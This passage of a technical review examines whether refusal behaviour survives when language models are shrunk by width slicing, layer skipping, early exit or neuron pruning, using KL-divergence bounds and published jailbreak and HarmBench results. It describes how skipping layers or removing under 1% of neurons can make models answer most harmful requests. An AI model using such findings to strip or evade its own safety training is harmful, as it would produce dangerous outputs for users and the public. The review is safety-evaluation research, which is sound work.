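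When models are nested by depth, their activations are identical in the layers they share. The first 24 layers of the 3B Matryoshka model do the same computation as the 500M model, so the larger model can reuse the smaller one's stored results. Any difference in their answers comes from the larger model's 15 additional layers and the separate output stages.

With width slicing, by contrast, MatFormer's S and XL models process the same prompt differently from the first feed-forward block onward. They start from the same embeddings and run the same first attention block, so their activations are identical up to that point. S then leaves out most of the feed-forward neurons, and the two residual streams differ from there on.

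Zaccone, Trost and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix-LM*, put it this way: "parameter nesting does not ensure representation nesting". When a layer's inputs and outputs both become narrower, the outputs that the submodel keeps have this form in the full model:

kept outputs = (kept weights × kept inputs) + (other weights × dropped inputs)

The submodel computes only the first term. To see how much this matters, the team compared activations across the widths of a slimmable network, an older type of elastic network that narrows every layer. They used ResNet-20, a small image classifier that sorts pictures into 100 categories. The activations differed between widths, and the differences accumulated from layer to layer. Penalizing these differences during training didn't remove them. The wide network also couldn't safely reuse the narrow network's activations, because this changed some of its predictions.

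This compares nested widths directly, but in an image classifier, which is very different from a chatbot. For language models, the evidence from *MatFormer* is indirect. During speculative decoding, S can continue from attention data that XL computed and stored. Sharing this data raised the speed-up from 1.14 to 1.16 times on one benchmark and from 1.11 to 1.14 on another, which would be unlikely if S could not use XL's internal vectors. MatFormer's image models also kept roughly the same distances between images across model sizes. When the researchers encoded a database with the full model and searched it with a submodel that needed 40% less computation, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Such searches almost always failed with separately trained models.

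A submodel's activations can match the full model's exactly. Zaccone and colleagues removed every connection from the later channels back to the earlier ones, so widening the network can't alter what the narrow part computes. *ShellElastic* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design and proves that each submodel's hidden states are an exact prefix of the full model's. Zaccone and colleagues report that removing connections leads to about 5% higher loss than an unrestricted network with the same number of parameters.

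The submodel and the full model can give different answers even when every activation they have in common is identical. In *Prefix-LM*'s design, the full model's score for each possible next token is the submodel's score plus a correction from the extra channels. Suppose that after a harmful request the submodel gives "Sure" a score of 2.0 and "Sorry" a score of 1.5, and the extra channels add 1.0 to "Sorry" and nothing to "Sure". The submodel then complies, while the full model refuses because its score for "Sorry" is 2.5.

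### What a KL divergence guarantees

Since activations don't settle the matter, the argument for skipping safety tests has to rest on the outputs. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, shows how much a given KL divergence can guarantee. For any event A, such as "the answer is harmful":

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL / 2)

Here P(A) is the probability of the event under the full model and Q(A) is its probability under the submodel. The KL divergence must cover complete answers. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (Mirzanejad, 2026) calculates this by adding up the KL divergence at each token and averaging over answers that the full model generates. The paper applies the inequality to a related problem, models that ignore part of their context to save computation.

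Small differences per token therefore add up quickly. For an answer of 50 tokens:

| KL per token | KL for the whole answer | Largest possible gap in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.000004 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

At 0.02 nats per token, the inequality guarantees very little, because it allows a gap of 71 percentage points between the two models' rates of harmful answers. If the full model never gives a harmful answer, a sharper formula caps the submodel's rate at 1 − e^(−KL), which is 63% for the first row and about 5% for the second.

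The published losses give a rough idea of where real submodels fall. As Mirzanejad notes, on text that the full model generates, the KL divergence equals the submodel's loss minus the full model's. The losses below come from real text instead, so these are estimates:

| Pair | Loss gap per token | Over 50 tokens | Largest possible gap in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatFormer, S and XL | 0.124 | 6.2 | No limit |
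| MatFormer, L and XL | 0.040 | 2.0 | No limit |
| ShellElastic, second-largest and largest | 0.017 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The ShellElastic figures are for its biggest family, whose full model has 1.69 billion parameters. All three estimates may be too low, because two models with the same loss can still disagree. But none of these models had learned to refuse. Refusals from aligned models follow stock phrases, so two sizes of an aligned model might differ much less on refusals than on web text.

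A large KL divergence doesn't show that a submodel is unsafe, either. Suppose both models always refuse, but the full model begins with "I can't" 90% of the time and "I'm sorry" 10% of the time, while the submodel does the reverse. If each opening counts as a single choice, the KL divergence is about 1.8 nats, and Pinsker's inequality allows a gap of up to 94 percentage points in refusal rates, though the actual gap is zero.

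### Rare prompts and opening words

The averages in these studies come from ordinary text, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose a submodel's KL divergence averages only 0.05 nats per answer over all prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. If the models agree perfectly on everything else, the KL divergence on each harmful prompt could be 500 nats and the average would still be 0.05. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound at 2 nats or more. To guarantee 0.05 nats on the harmful prompts from the overall average alone, a developer would need that average to be at most 0.000005 nats.

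Averaging over the tokens of a single answer can also hide a failure. In the previous section's example, the full model refused with 95% probability at the start of an answer and the submodel with 50%, a KL divergence of 0.49 nats. If the models agree perfectly on the other 49 tokens, the average is only 0.01 nats per token, half the figure in the first row of the Pinsker table. But the refusal rates still differ by 45 percentage points, close to Pinsker's limit of 50 points for a divergence of 0.49 nats.

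Counting matching tokens has the same weakness. Two models can rank the same token highest at 49 of the 50 positions in a refusal (98% agreement) and differ only at the first position. With greedy decoding, one model then refuses and the other may comply, because each new token depends on those before it.

Experiments on ordinary, full-size models suggest that the first words of an answer do matter this much. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the Gemma-7B base model, the same words reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

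Conversely, starting the aligned models' answers with the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised the share of harmful responses from near zero to over 50%. A shift in an extracted submodel's opening words could have the same effect.

The more firmly the full model refuses, the further a submodel must diverge from it to reverse the refusal. Mirzanejad proves that the most likely token can't change if the KL divergence at that position is below m²/2, where m is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If the full model gives "Sorry" 95% and "Sure" 5%, m is 0.9, and "Sorry" stays the most likely token at any divergence below about 0.4 nats. If the split is 55% to 45%, the limit is only 0.005 nats. Borderline requests are therefore the most likely to switch between refusal and compliance after extraction.

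### What would have to be measured

To use agreement in place of a safety test, a developer would need to measure it between an aligned full model and the exact submodel to be released, using harmful requests. The full model should generate the answers, because the rule for adding up KL divergence across tokens assumes this. The developer would also need to report the total divergence for each answer instead of an average per token, and show the opening tokens separately.

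How low the divergence between the submodel and the full model must be depends on what the developer means by safety surviving. A low average divergence over many harmful requests limits how much the two models' overall rates of unsafe responses can differ on requests of that kind. To claim that the submodel makes the same decision as the full model on each request, the developer needs a low divergence on every request. With greedy decoding, Mirzanejad's rule guarantees that the two answers are identical if the KL divergence stays below m²/2 at every token of the full model's answer.

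False refusals must be measured separately, on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Attacks are harder to cover, because a low average on a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence about how the submodel responds to prompts that an attacker has tailored to it.

None of the studies of nested language models described here reports KL divergence on harmful requests. A developer with a suitable set of requests could test safety more directly by running both models and comparing their answers, but KL divergence can reveal a weakened refusal before the answers change. If the probability of refusing drops from 99% to 90%, greedy decoding still produces a refusal every time, and a tester who samples one answer per request has a 90% chance of seeing a refusal each time. The probabilities of the opening tokens show the drop in a single run.

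## What happens to refusals when layers are skipped or removed?

Two studies from October 2026 gave harmful requests to language models running with some of their layers missing. Li and Harris found that models that skip layers give far more harmful answers than the original. Najmuldeen and Mousavi found that one model was much harder to jailbreak when they cut it off about halfway up. These results seem to contradict each other, but the two teams removed different layers, used different prompts and probably started from different kinds of model. Neither team tested a submodel that had trained alongside its full model, so both studies are only indirect evidence about elastic networks.

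### Four ways to leave out layers

Li and Harris's main comparison starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model that has been through alignment training. They applied four existing methods to it.

*Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) introduced FlexiDepth, which chooses which layers to skip for each token. It adds a router to each of the last 16 layers, and the router gives each token's vector a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the token goes through the layer as usual. Otherwise, the token skips the attention block, and a small adapter with a sixteenth as many hidden neurons replaces the feed-forward block. The layer still stores the skipped token's keys and values, the vectors that later tokens use to attend to it.

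The original weights stay frozen. The routers and adapters learn from Tulu-v2, a collection of instructions and answers, by minimizing this loss:

loss = next-token loss + α × average over tokens of (sum of the router scores)²

A larger α makes the model skip more layers. When Luo and colleagues tuned the model to skip 8 of its 32 layers, its average score on six benchmarks was 100.7% of the original's, but none of the six tests refusal. The number of layers skipped also depends on the task. The model used about 22 layers per token to copy a paragraph and 30 to continue one.

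*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025), a later method from the same team, skips only feed-forward blocks. Whether it skips one depends on how much the attention block in the same layer has just changed the token's vector.

The other two methods permanently reduce the number of layers. *ShortGPT* (2024) scores each layer by how much it contributes and deletes the lowest-scoring layers. It reports keeping up to about 90% of a model's performance with about 25% fewer parameters. LaCo merges groups of layers into one. Li and Harris used each method to cut Llama from 32 layers to 24.

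The ShortGPT model fits the definition of a nested submodel, because all its weights come from the full model. But nobody had trained Llama to work at that depth, so the result shows what extraction does to a network that isn't elastic. LaCo's merged layers contain new weights, so its model doesn't fit the definition.

### Unsafe responses

The unsafe-response rates, in percent, were:

| | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | JailbreakBench attacks | StrongREJECT |
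|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 8.33 | 3.77 | 9.00 | 4.50 | 0.32 |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67 | 11.95 | 55.44 | 41.00 | 1.60 |
| DiffSkip | 31.25 | 11.95 | 45.56 | 34.50 | 2.24 |
| LaCo | 41.67 | 20.75 | 62.94 | 43.50 | 25.88 |
| ShortGPT | 60.42 | 70.44 | 87.00 | 65.50 | 73.16 |

The prompt counts here are inferred from the percentages. On WildJailbreak, 8.33%, 41.67% and 31.25% would be 8, 40 and 30 prompts out of 96, and Li and Harris mention a fixed set of 96 requests in another test. The HarmBench figures fit 159 prompts, and those for its human-written jailbreaks fit 1,600.

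If they are right, the increase on WildJailbreak is far too large to be chance. FlexiDepth's rate is 33 percentage points above the full model's, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The 10-point gap between FlexiDepth and DiffSkip could easily be chance.

FlexiDepth failed on 40 prompts and the full model on 8, so FlexiDepth must have failed on at least 32 of the 88 prompts that the full model handled safely, which is more than a third of them.

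FlexiDepth and DiffSkip weaken refusal mostly on prompts written to get around it. On StrongREJECT's 313 plain harmful requests, FlexiDepth gave about five unsafe responses, compared with one for the full model. On JailbreakBench, its unsafe response rate was 2% for plain requests and 41% for attack prompts. The toy refusal margin from earlier may explain this difference. A plain request for a bomb recipe leaves the margin well above zero, so the model can lose a few contributions and still refuse, whereas a jailbreak prompt has already removed most of the margin.

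A developer who checked a layer-skipping model only on plain requests could therefore conclude that almost nothing had changed.

### How much was FlexiDepth skipping?

By a rough estimate, FlexiDepth skipped surprisingly little computation on WildJailbreak. Li and Harris report the total computation for each answer and the average answer length, which together give the computation per token. If the full model needs about 15 billion operations per token, or two per weight, then FlexiDepth used about 94% of that on WildJailbreak and 80% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The same calculation gives 78% for ShortGPT, which is about right for a model that keeps 24 of 32 layers.

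*Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its FlexiDepth model, set to skip less than Luo and colleagues' default, ran 89.18% of its 32 layers on ordinary instructions, skipping about 3.5. It was 1.94% slower per token than the same model running every layer, because routing takes time.

For comparison, Gemma 3n's E2B drops 5 of 35 layers and narrows the rest. The difference is that Google trained E2B at that size.

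FlexiDepth also used more computation per answer than the full model on WildJailbreak. Its answers averaged 358 tokens, compared with 123 for the full model, because a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces.

### Which models were simply broken?

A model that can no longer write a coherent sentence may also stop refusing, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean that it has lost its safety training. The remaining measurements help to distinguish a loss of safety training from a general loss of ability. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound alarming, and the loop rate is the share of answers to harmful WildJailbreak prompts that fell into repetition. All figures are percentages.

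| | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, harmless WildJailbreak prompts | Loop rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 4.40 | 21.88 | 0.00 | 70.36 |
| FlexiDepth | 12.00 | 5.47 | 4.17 | 65.66 |
| DiffSkip | 12.00 | 7.81 | 91.67 | 63.28 |
| LaCo | 46.40 | 34.38 | 88.54 | 2.58 |
| ShortGPT | 76.80 | 46.88 | 97.92 | 2.05 |

The ShortGPT and LaCo models were broken: they could solve hardly any grade-school mathematics problems, and nearly all their answers looped. ShortGPT's HarmBench score rose from 3.77% to 70.44%, but the same model also "refused" 77% of harmless questions. The automatic judge had to label repetitive text, and a label of "harmful" doesn't mean that the text would have helped anyone do harm.

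LaCo's result may also depend on how Li and Harris merged the layers. Their LaCo model scored 33.86% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Luo and colleagues also used LaCo to remove 8 layers from the same Llama model, and their version scored 65.6%.

Testing safety after smaller cuts would be more informative. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a model pruned with ShortGPT still solved 53.6% of GSM8K problems with 4 layers removed, but only 0.1% with 8 removed. Li and Harris measured safety only at the larger cut, after the model had lost most of its ability.

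DiffSkip looped on 95% of GSM8K problems and still got 63% of them right, so it probably reached the answer and then failed to stop. Luo and colleagues report in *DiffSkip* that the method works even when generating long text, so Li and Harris's set-up might have mishandled the stop signal. However, DiffSkip's scores on harder tasks fell sharply, from 31% to 12% on one coding benchmark.

That leaves FlexiDepth as the cleanest evidence from Llama. It rarely looped and lost less than five points on GSM8K, yet its unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak was five times the original model's. It did show some damage, though. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* describes an answer about wrapping a present that repeated the steps for cutting and taping the paper.

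### Worse judgement, or more willingness to comply?

A rise in harmful answers can have two causes. The model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may tell them apart as well as before and refuse less readily. Signal detection theory separates these with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of harmful prompts handled safely) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

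Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt scores zero. Applied to Li and Harris's WildJailbreak figures, and counting every safe response as a refusal, the formula gives:

| | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 92% | 22% | 2.2 |
| DiffSkip | 69% | 8% | 1.9 |
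| FlexiDepth | 58% | 5% | 1.8 |
| LaCo | 58% | 34% | 0.6 |
| ShortGPT | 40% | 47% | −0.2 |

The differences between the top three rows are within sampling error, so most of FlexiDepth's change on these prompts looks like a general increase in compliance. ShortGPT no longer distinguished at all between prompts it should refuse and prompts it should answer.

The XSTest results don't fit this account. FlexiDepth refused about 30 of 250 harmless questions, compared with 11 for the full model. Layer skipping therefore increased refusals for some kinds of prompt and reduced them for others, and a developer couldn't correct that by making the model more cautious overall.

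### Router-Tuning on Qwen

Li and Harris also tested Router-Tuning, which adds simpler routers to a finished model. They applied it to a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three versions. One can skip whole layers, one can skip attention blocks, and one can skip feed-forward blocks. The figures are again percentages.

| | Unsafe, HarmBench | False refusals, XSTest | Loop rate | GSM8K accuracy |
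|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full depth | 4.40 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 70.74 |
| Skips whole layers | 81.13 | 1.60 | 2.08 | 72.02 |
| Skips attention blocks | 34.59 | 1.60 | 27.08 | 41.17 |
| Skips feed-forward blocks | 42.14 | 10.80 | 3.12 | 73.46 |

The first of the three versions looks like the perfect example of capability surviving while safety disappears. It solves mathematics problems as well as the original and answers four out of five plain harmful requests. (It did lose 18 points on MMLU.)

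But it may have skipped almost nothing. On GSM8K, its answers were 6% longer than Qwen's and took 7% more computation, so it didn't save any computation per token. On WildJailbreak, the feed-forward version's answers were as long as Qwen's and took 2% more computation. Luo and colleagues' test of Router-Tuning on Llama also suggests that these models skipped little, because Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell to 3.9% when it was made to skip 8 whole layers.

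Further training can change how many modules a router skips. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* describes a system called SkipGPT that ran 81% of its modules before further training changed the vectors its router reads, and 97% afterwards.

If the Router-Tuning models were running nearly all their layers, skipping layers can't explain why they stopped refusing. The training that installed the routers is the more likely cause, unless Li and Harris's computation figures count skipped blocks as if they had run. Either way, the Qwen results are weak evidence about skipping. But they suggest that making a finished model elastic could weaken its refusals, because that also requires training after alignment.

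### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Training may also have weakened FlexiDepth's refusals, since its routers and adapters learned from ordinary instructions. Li and Harris ran a test that helps rule out part of this explanation. They forced the trained model to run every layer it would have skipped while reading the prompt, writing the answer, or both.

| Layers restored | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, HarmBench | False refusals, XSTest |
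|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| While reading | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| While answering | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

With everything restored, the model was about as safe as the original Llama. The frozen weights could still produce refusals, and the loss of safety came from the paths that bypassed them. Those paths contain adapters, so the experiment can't separate the harm caused by the missing layers from the harm caused by their replacements. Small differences from the original remain, perhaps because FlexiDepth multiplies each feed-forward update by the router's score even when the layer runs.

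The rows for WildJailbreak probably don't all use the same prompts. The last three rates equal 24, 91 and 19 out of 250, and none is possible with 96 prompts. The 41.67% in the first row is possible with 96 prompts but not with 250. Li and Harris seem to have carried that figure over from their main comparison. If so, the drop from 41.67% to 9.6% may partly reflect a different set of prompts.

The contrast between reading and answering doesn't depend on the doubtful row. Running the model at full depth while reading gave 9.6% unsafe responses, and running it at full depth while answering gave 36.4%, apparently on the same 250 prompts. HarmBench shows the same pattern at lower rates, with 8 unsafe responses out of 159 for full depth while reading and 21 for full depth while answering.

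A likely reason is that the model generates each answer token using keys and values it stored while reading the prompt. If it skipped a layer that would have marked the request as something to refuse, the stored vectors lack that mark, and running more layers later can't restore it.

When only the reading phase was restored to full depth, false refusals on XSTest more than doubled, to 27.6%. They fell again when the answering phase also ran at full depth. FlexiDepth had not been trained to read at one depth and answer at another.

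An extracted submodel uses the same layers to read the prompt and write the response, so it doesn't have this problem, but a model family can if users can switch sizes partway through, as they can with Star Elastic. FlexiDepth's design is only loosely similar to Star Elastic's, but its results suggest that the size used for reading matters more for refusing harmful requests than the size used for writing. They also suggest that reading with one size and writing with another can lead to worse behavior on harmless requests than using either size throughout.

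### One layer at a time

Li and Harris then restored each layer from 17 to 32, one at a time, and left FlexiDepth's other choices unchanged. With no layer restored, 50.0% of responses were unsafe. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model processed the prompt reduced this to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. Restoring layer 18 only while the model generated its answer also had no effect.

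The percentages are consistent with 32 prompts, with 16 unsafe responses at the start, 7 after restoring layer 18 or 20, and 15 after restoring layer 23. The starting rate is 50.0% here but 41.67% in the main comparison, which also suggests that the two tests used different sets of prompts. Li and Harris tried 16 layers in three settings each, and with so few prompts, the best of those 48 results probably overstate how much restoring layers 18 and 20 helps. A drop from 16 to 7 would be convincing if they had chosen the layer in advance. Someone should repeat the test on more prompts before treating these two layers as special.

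The broader finding that some layers matter much more than others is better supported. In a separate test, which also used a probe for harmful intent, Li and Harris changed one layer at a time on individual prompts. Skipping one more layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, but the model still refused in another 170 cases. In one of the six, the model wrote a fake news report about a government disaster that it had refused to write when layer 21 was running.

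Removing one layer rarely reverses a refusal, yet restoring one layer to a model that is skipping several may repair many failures. Both make sense if the full model normally refuses by some margin and skipping several layers reduces that margin to near zero, where one layer's contribution can decide whether the model refuses.

This is another reason to worry about choosing which layers to drop by their effect on ordinary text, as ShortGPT does. Depth alone is also a poor guide to safety, since two 30-layer submodels could differ widely if they dropped different layers.

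### Cutting off the end

Najmuldeen and Mousavi study early exit using the method from *Balcony* (Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which adds a trained transformer block at each exit of a frozen model. Each block has about 200 million parameters and starts as a copy of the model's last layer, which already works with the model's output stage.

The new blocks learn by distillation on 31.5 billion tokens from Cosmopedia V2, a corpus of synthetic educational text that probably contains few harmful requests.

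Najmuldeen and Mousavi put exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of two 32-layer models, LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA2-7B. They ran the optimized-string attack described earlier on 50 requests from each of two benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench. For LLaMA3-8B, the attack success rates and two measures of general ability were:

| Exit | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
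| Layer 15 | 4% | 2% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| Layer 18 | 12% | 0% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| Layer 21 | 12% | 12% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Full model | 28% | 28% | 79.2% | 62.1% |

HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

For LLaMA2-7B, attack success rose only from 36% at layer 15 to 44% for the full model on HarmBench, and from 46% to 54% on AdvBench.

Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that shallow exits are consistently more robust than deep ones. With 50 requests per test, the data support this for only one of the two models, LLaMA3-8B. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 2 requests when that model exited at layer 15 and on 14 when it ran in full. The difference is 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 38), and a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 500 tries if both were equally robust.

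For LLaMA2-7B, the counts are 18 and 22, and the interval is −11 to 27 points. Because the same requests were tested at each depth, comparing results request by request could be more sensitive. But even if the full model failed on the same 18 requests plus 4 more, chance would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight. Pooling the two benchmarks is also inconclusive.

### Had these models learned to refuse?

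It is unclear whether the backbones had any safety training to lose. Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe them as "pretrained" and never as chat or instruct models, the usual names for versions with alignment training, but elsewhere they call the original model "safety-aligned".

The benchmark scores suggest that they used base models. Their LLaMA2-7B scored 69.1% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the same as the pretrained model in *Balcony*. Their LLaMA3-8B scored 73.4%, compared with 73.6% in *Balcony*. On HellaSwag, their LLaMA3-8B scored 79.2%, while Li and Harris measured 69.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Differences in test set-up can move such scores by a few points, but a gap of about ten points is large.

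If these were base models, the study measured how easily an attack can steer a text predictor, and it is still unknown whether refusal training survives an early exit.

The paper doesn't give a refusal rate without the attack, so an attack success rate of 44% could mean that the attack got the model to answer many requests it would otherwise have refused, or that it made no difference. Base models answer many harmful requests without any attack. In the experiments on shallow alignment described earlier, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions, which is higher than the 44% and 54% that Najmuldeen and Mousavi measured with an attack. The requests and judges differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

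### Less vulnerable, or less able?

Low attack success can also mean that the model is too weak to write a harmful answer. The judge counts a success only when the answer is harmful, so a muddled reply counts as a failed attack, just as a refusal does.

LLaMA3-8B's exit at layer 15 fits this explanation well. Its MMLU score is half the full model's, and its HellaSwag score is 27 points lower. LLaMA2-7B's exit at the same layer loses less, 13 points on HellaSwag and 4 on MMLU, and is nearly as easy to attack as its full model. Najmuldeen and Mousavi suggest that LLaMA3-8B's apparent robustness comes from how little capability has formed at that depth, but they also argue that the exit's scores are too good for a model that has simply broken down.

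Adding the attack string barely lowers any exit's benchmark scores, which shows that the string doesn't damage the model. But the shallow exit was already weaker before the attack.

At layer 18, the attack succeeded on only 12% and 0% of requests. This is harder to attribute to lost ability, because the MMLU score there matches the full model's. But MMLU is multiple choice, and a model can pick the right letter without being able to write a page of instructions. The score on HellaSwag, which is closer to writing, was still 21 points below the full model's.

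Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, read the output of intermediate layers directly, without Balcony's extra block. They found that the quality was "extremely low" in very early layers and improved gradually, and that early layers were often confident in wrong answers. They therefore allowed exits only from layer 16 onwards in their 32-layer models. Balcony's trained block should make the output at layer 15 better than reading that layer directly, but how much better is unknown for long answers.

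The same study also suggests why some of the robustness could be real. When Wynn and colleagues gave models examples with wrong labels, accuracy often peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell as later layers picked up the misleading pattern. An attack string is also misleading context, so a model that stops early might follow it less. However, their tasks were classification and question answering, and none involved refusing a request.

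### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The kind of cut explains part of the difference. FlexiDepth keeps the first 16 layers intact and skips mostly in the middle of the last 16, so a token still passes through most of the final layers, which prepare the output. An early exit skips all of those final layers. *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* found that pretrained models tolerate skipped layers much better than early exits. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, an early-exit model called LayerSkip solved 0.4% of GSM8K problems with its last 4 layers cut off, while a model without 4 layers selected by ShortGPT solved 53.6%.

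A model with a few layers skipped can stay fluent while losing refusals, which raises its unsafe-response rate. A model that stops halfway through its layers also loses fluency, which can lower its attack success rate even if its refusals are no stronger.

The two studies also used different prompts. Li and Harris gave every model the same fixed list, so their rates show how each model would respond to requests already in circulation. Najmuldeen and Mousavi fitted a new string to each exit. A model could do badly on the first test and well on the second if it complies easily with a plausible story but is hard for an automatic search to steer.

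If Najmuldeen and Mousavi's backbones were base models, the starting points also differed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had strong refusals that skipping could weaken, while a base model has only a weak tendency to refuse, learned in pretraining.

For these reasons, the Balcony results don't offset the SafeDepth ones. There is better evidence that shallower versions of aligned models lose their safety than that they keep it. But most of the evidence for that loss comes from one method, FlexiDepth, on one 8-billion-parameter model, with a router skipping layers after alignment training had finished. A submodel trained to refuse at its own depth could do much better, but neither study tested one.

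## What happens to refusals when the network is made narrower?

Nobody seems to have published refusal rates for two widths of the same elastic language model, though the search for them was not exhaustive. This is a large gap because Gemma 3n and Star Elastic both rely mainly on width slicing.

The available evidence comes from removing neurons, attention heads or individual weights from ordinary models. Removing less than 1% of a model's neurons can make it answer most harmful requests, if those are the neurons that refusals depend on most. Cuts that don't target refusals have had less consistent effects, and elastic slicing doesn't target them either.

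### What developers have published

Gemma 3n is the obvious model to test because anyone can download both of its main sizes, E2B and E4B. NVIDIA's *Gemma 3n e2b-it Overview* lists scores for both, such as 72.2% and 78.6% on HellaSwag, but the benchmarks it names test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, not refusals. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry only for E4B. In a March 2026 scan, E4B passed all 256 trials of a probe that checks how a model continues text involving contentious terms. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and a test of toxic wording is weak evidence of whether a model will refuse requests for bomb recipes.

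The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* comes closer to comparing models by size. Google tested the models without safety filters and found "minimal policy violations" across all sizes, but the report doesn't give figures for each size. Gemma 4's E2B is also probably not nested in its E4B. Taghibakhshi and colleagues report no refusal rates for Star Elastic.

The missing experiment would require few resources. Both Gemma 3n models are small enough to run on a phone, and the public benchmarks from the previous section could supply the prompts.

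### How few neurons can a refusal depend on?

*NeuroStrike* (2025) reports the largest effect. Removing an average of 0.4% of the feed-forward neurons in a range of models raised the share of malicious prompts they answered from 12.1% to 76.9%. Models trained to reason were just as vulnerable.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues used pruning to look for the weights behind safe behaviour. According to Zong and colleagues, Wei's team found that safety depended on around 3% of the parameters, or 2.5% of the ranks, which are the independent directions in a weight matrix. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1 to 5% of the neurons badly weakened safety but barely affected general ability.

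A different kind of experiment adds safety to a model instead of removing it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, worked with Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They first trained each model to follow instructions, then gave a copy further training to avoid harm. To find the neurons that this second stage had changed most, they compared the activations of the two versions while they generated answers:

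change score of a neuron = √(average over tokens of (response after safety training − response before)²)

They then ran the version without safety training and, at every token, overwrote the activations of the top 20,000 neurons with those from the safety-trained version. These neurons make up 5.7% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The patched models recovered over 90% of the benefit of safety training, as scored by a separate model that rates the harmfulness of answers. Overwriting the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

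The recovery was weaker on HarmBench, where the scores Chen and colleagues report imply that patching closed 71% to 82% of the gap, depending on the model. Their safety training only rescaled the responses of feed-forward neurons, so its effects had to show up in those neurons and not in attention. Because the experiment adds responses, it shows that these neurons are enough to make a model safer, but not that the model would become unsafe without them. *NeuroStrike* provides better evidence for that because it removes neurons.

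### What a slice would remove

In the removal experiments, researchers chose neurons because refusals depended on them. Elastic slicing doesn't select neurons on that basis, but it removes far more neurons.

A model the size of Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. If refusals depend on 0.4% of them, that is about 1,800 neurons. If slicing removes these neurons in random order, a half-width slice will keep about half of them, and almost certainly between 45% and 55%, because random variation is proportionally small in a group this large. The slice will therefore lose hundreds of the neurons that refusals depend on, and this calculation can't show whether the remaining half can still produce a refusal.

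*NeuroStrike*'s 76.9% is therefore a poor forecast for a slice. That experiment removed all the neurons identified as important for safety and kept nearly everything else. A half-width slice loses only half of those neurons, and it also loses about half of the neurons that push the model towards complying. As in the earlier toy refusal margin, refusal depends on the sum of everything that remains.

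NVIDIA ranks the neurons in its elastic networks by how strongly they respond to its training mixture. Such a ranking may keep more of the safety neurons than a random order would. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons that mattered most for safety overlapped heavily with those that mattered most for helpfulness, but were distinct from those for other abilities, such as reasoning. A neuron that is active whenever the model writes a helpful answer is likely to rank high.

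The same finding is also a reason to worry about distillation after the cut. The shared neurons needed different activation patterns for helpfulness and safety, and when Chen and colleagues set them to the helpfulness pattern, the models became less safe. If the distillation data consists mostly of helpful answers, training could shift the neurons towards that pattern, even if the right neurons survive the cut. Nobody has checked whether this happens in an elastic model.

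### When removing "safety" parts changes little

Disabling the parts of a model that seem critical to refusal does not always stop it from refusing. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) identified the attention heads that seemed most involved in refusal and switched off up to 20 of them. Beforehand, Mistral refused 39 of 50 HarmBench prompts, LLaMA-3 refused 49 and Gemma refused all 50. Afterwards, at most one refusal per model turned into an answer. Switching off 20 random heads changed nothing. With only 50 prompts, the test could have missed a real loss of about one refusal in ten, but not a collapse like the one in *NeuroStrike*.

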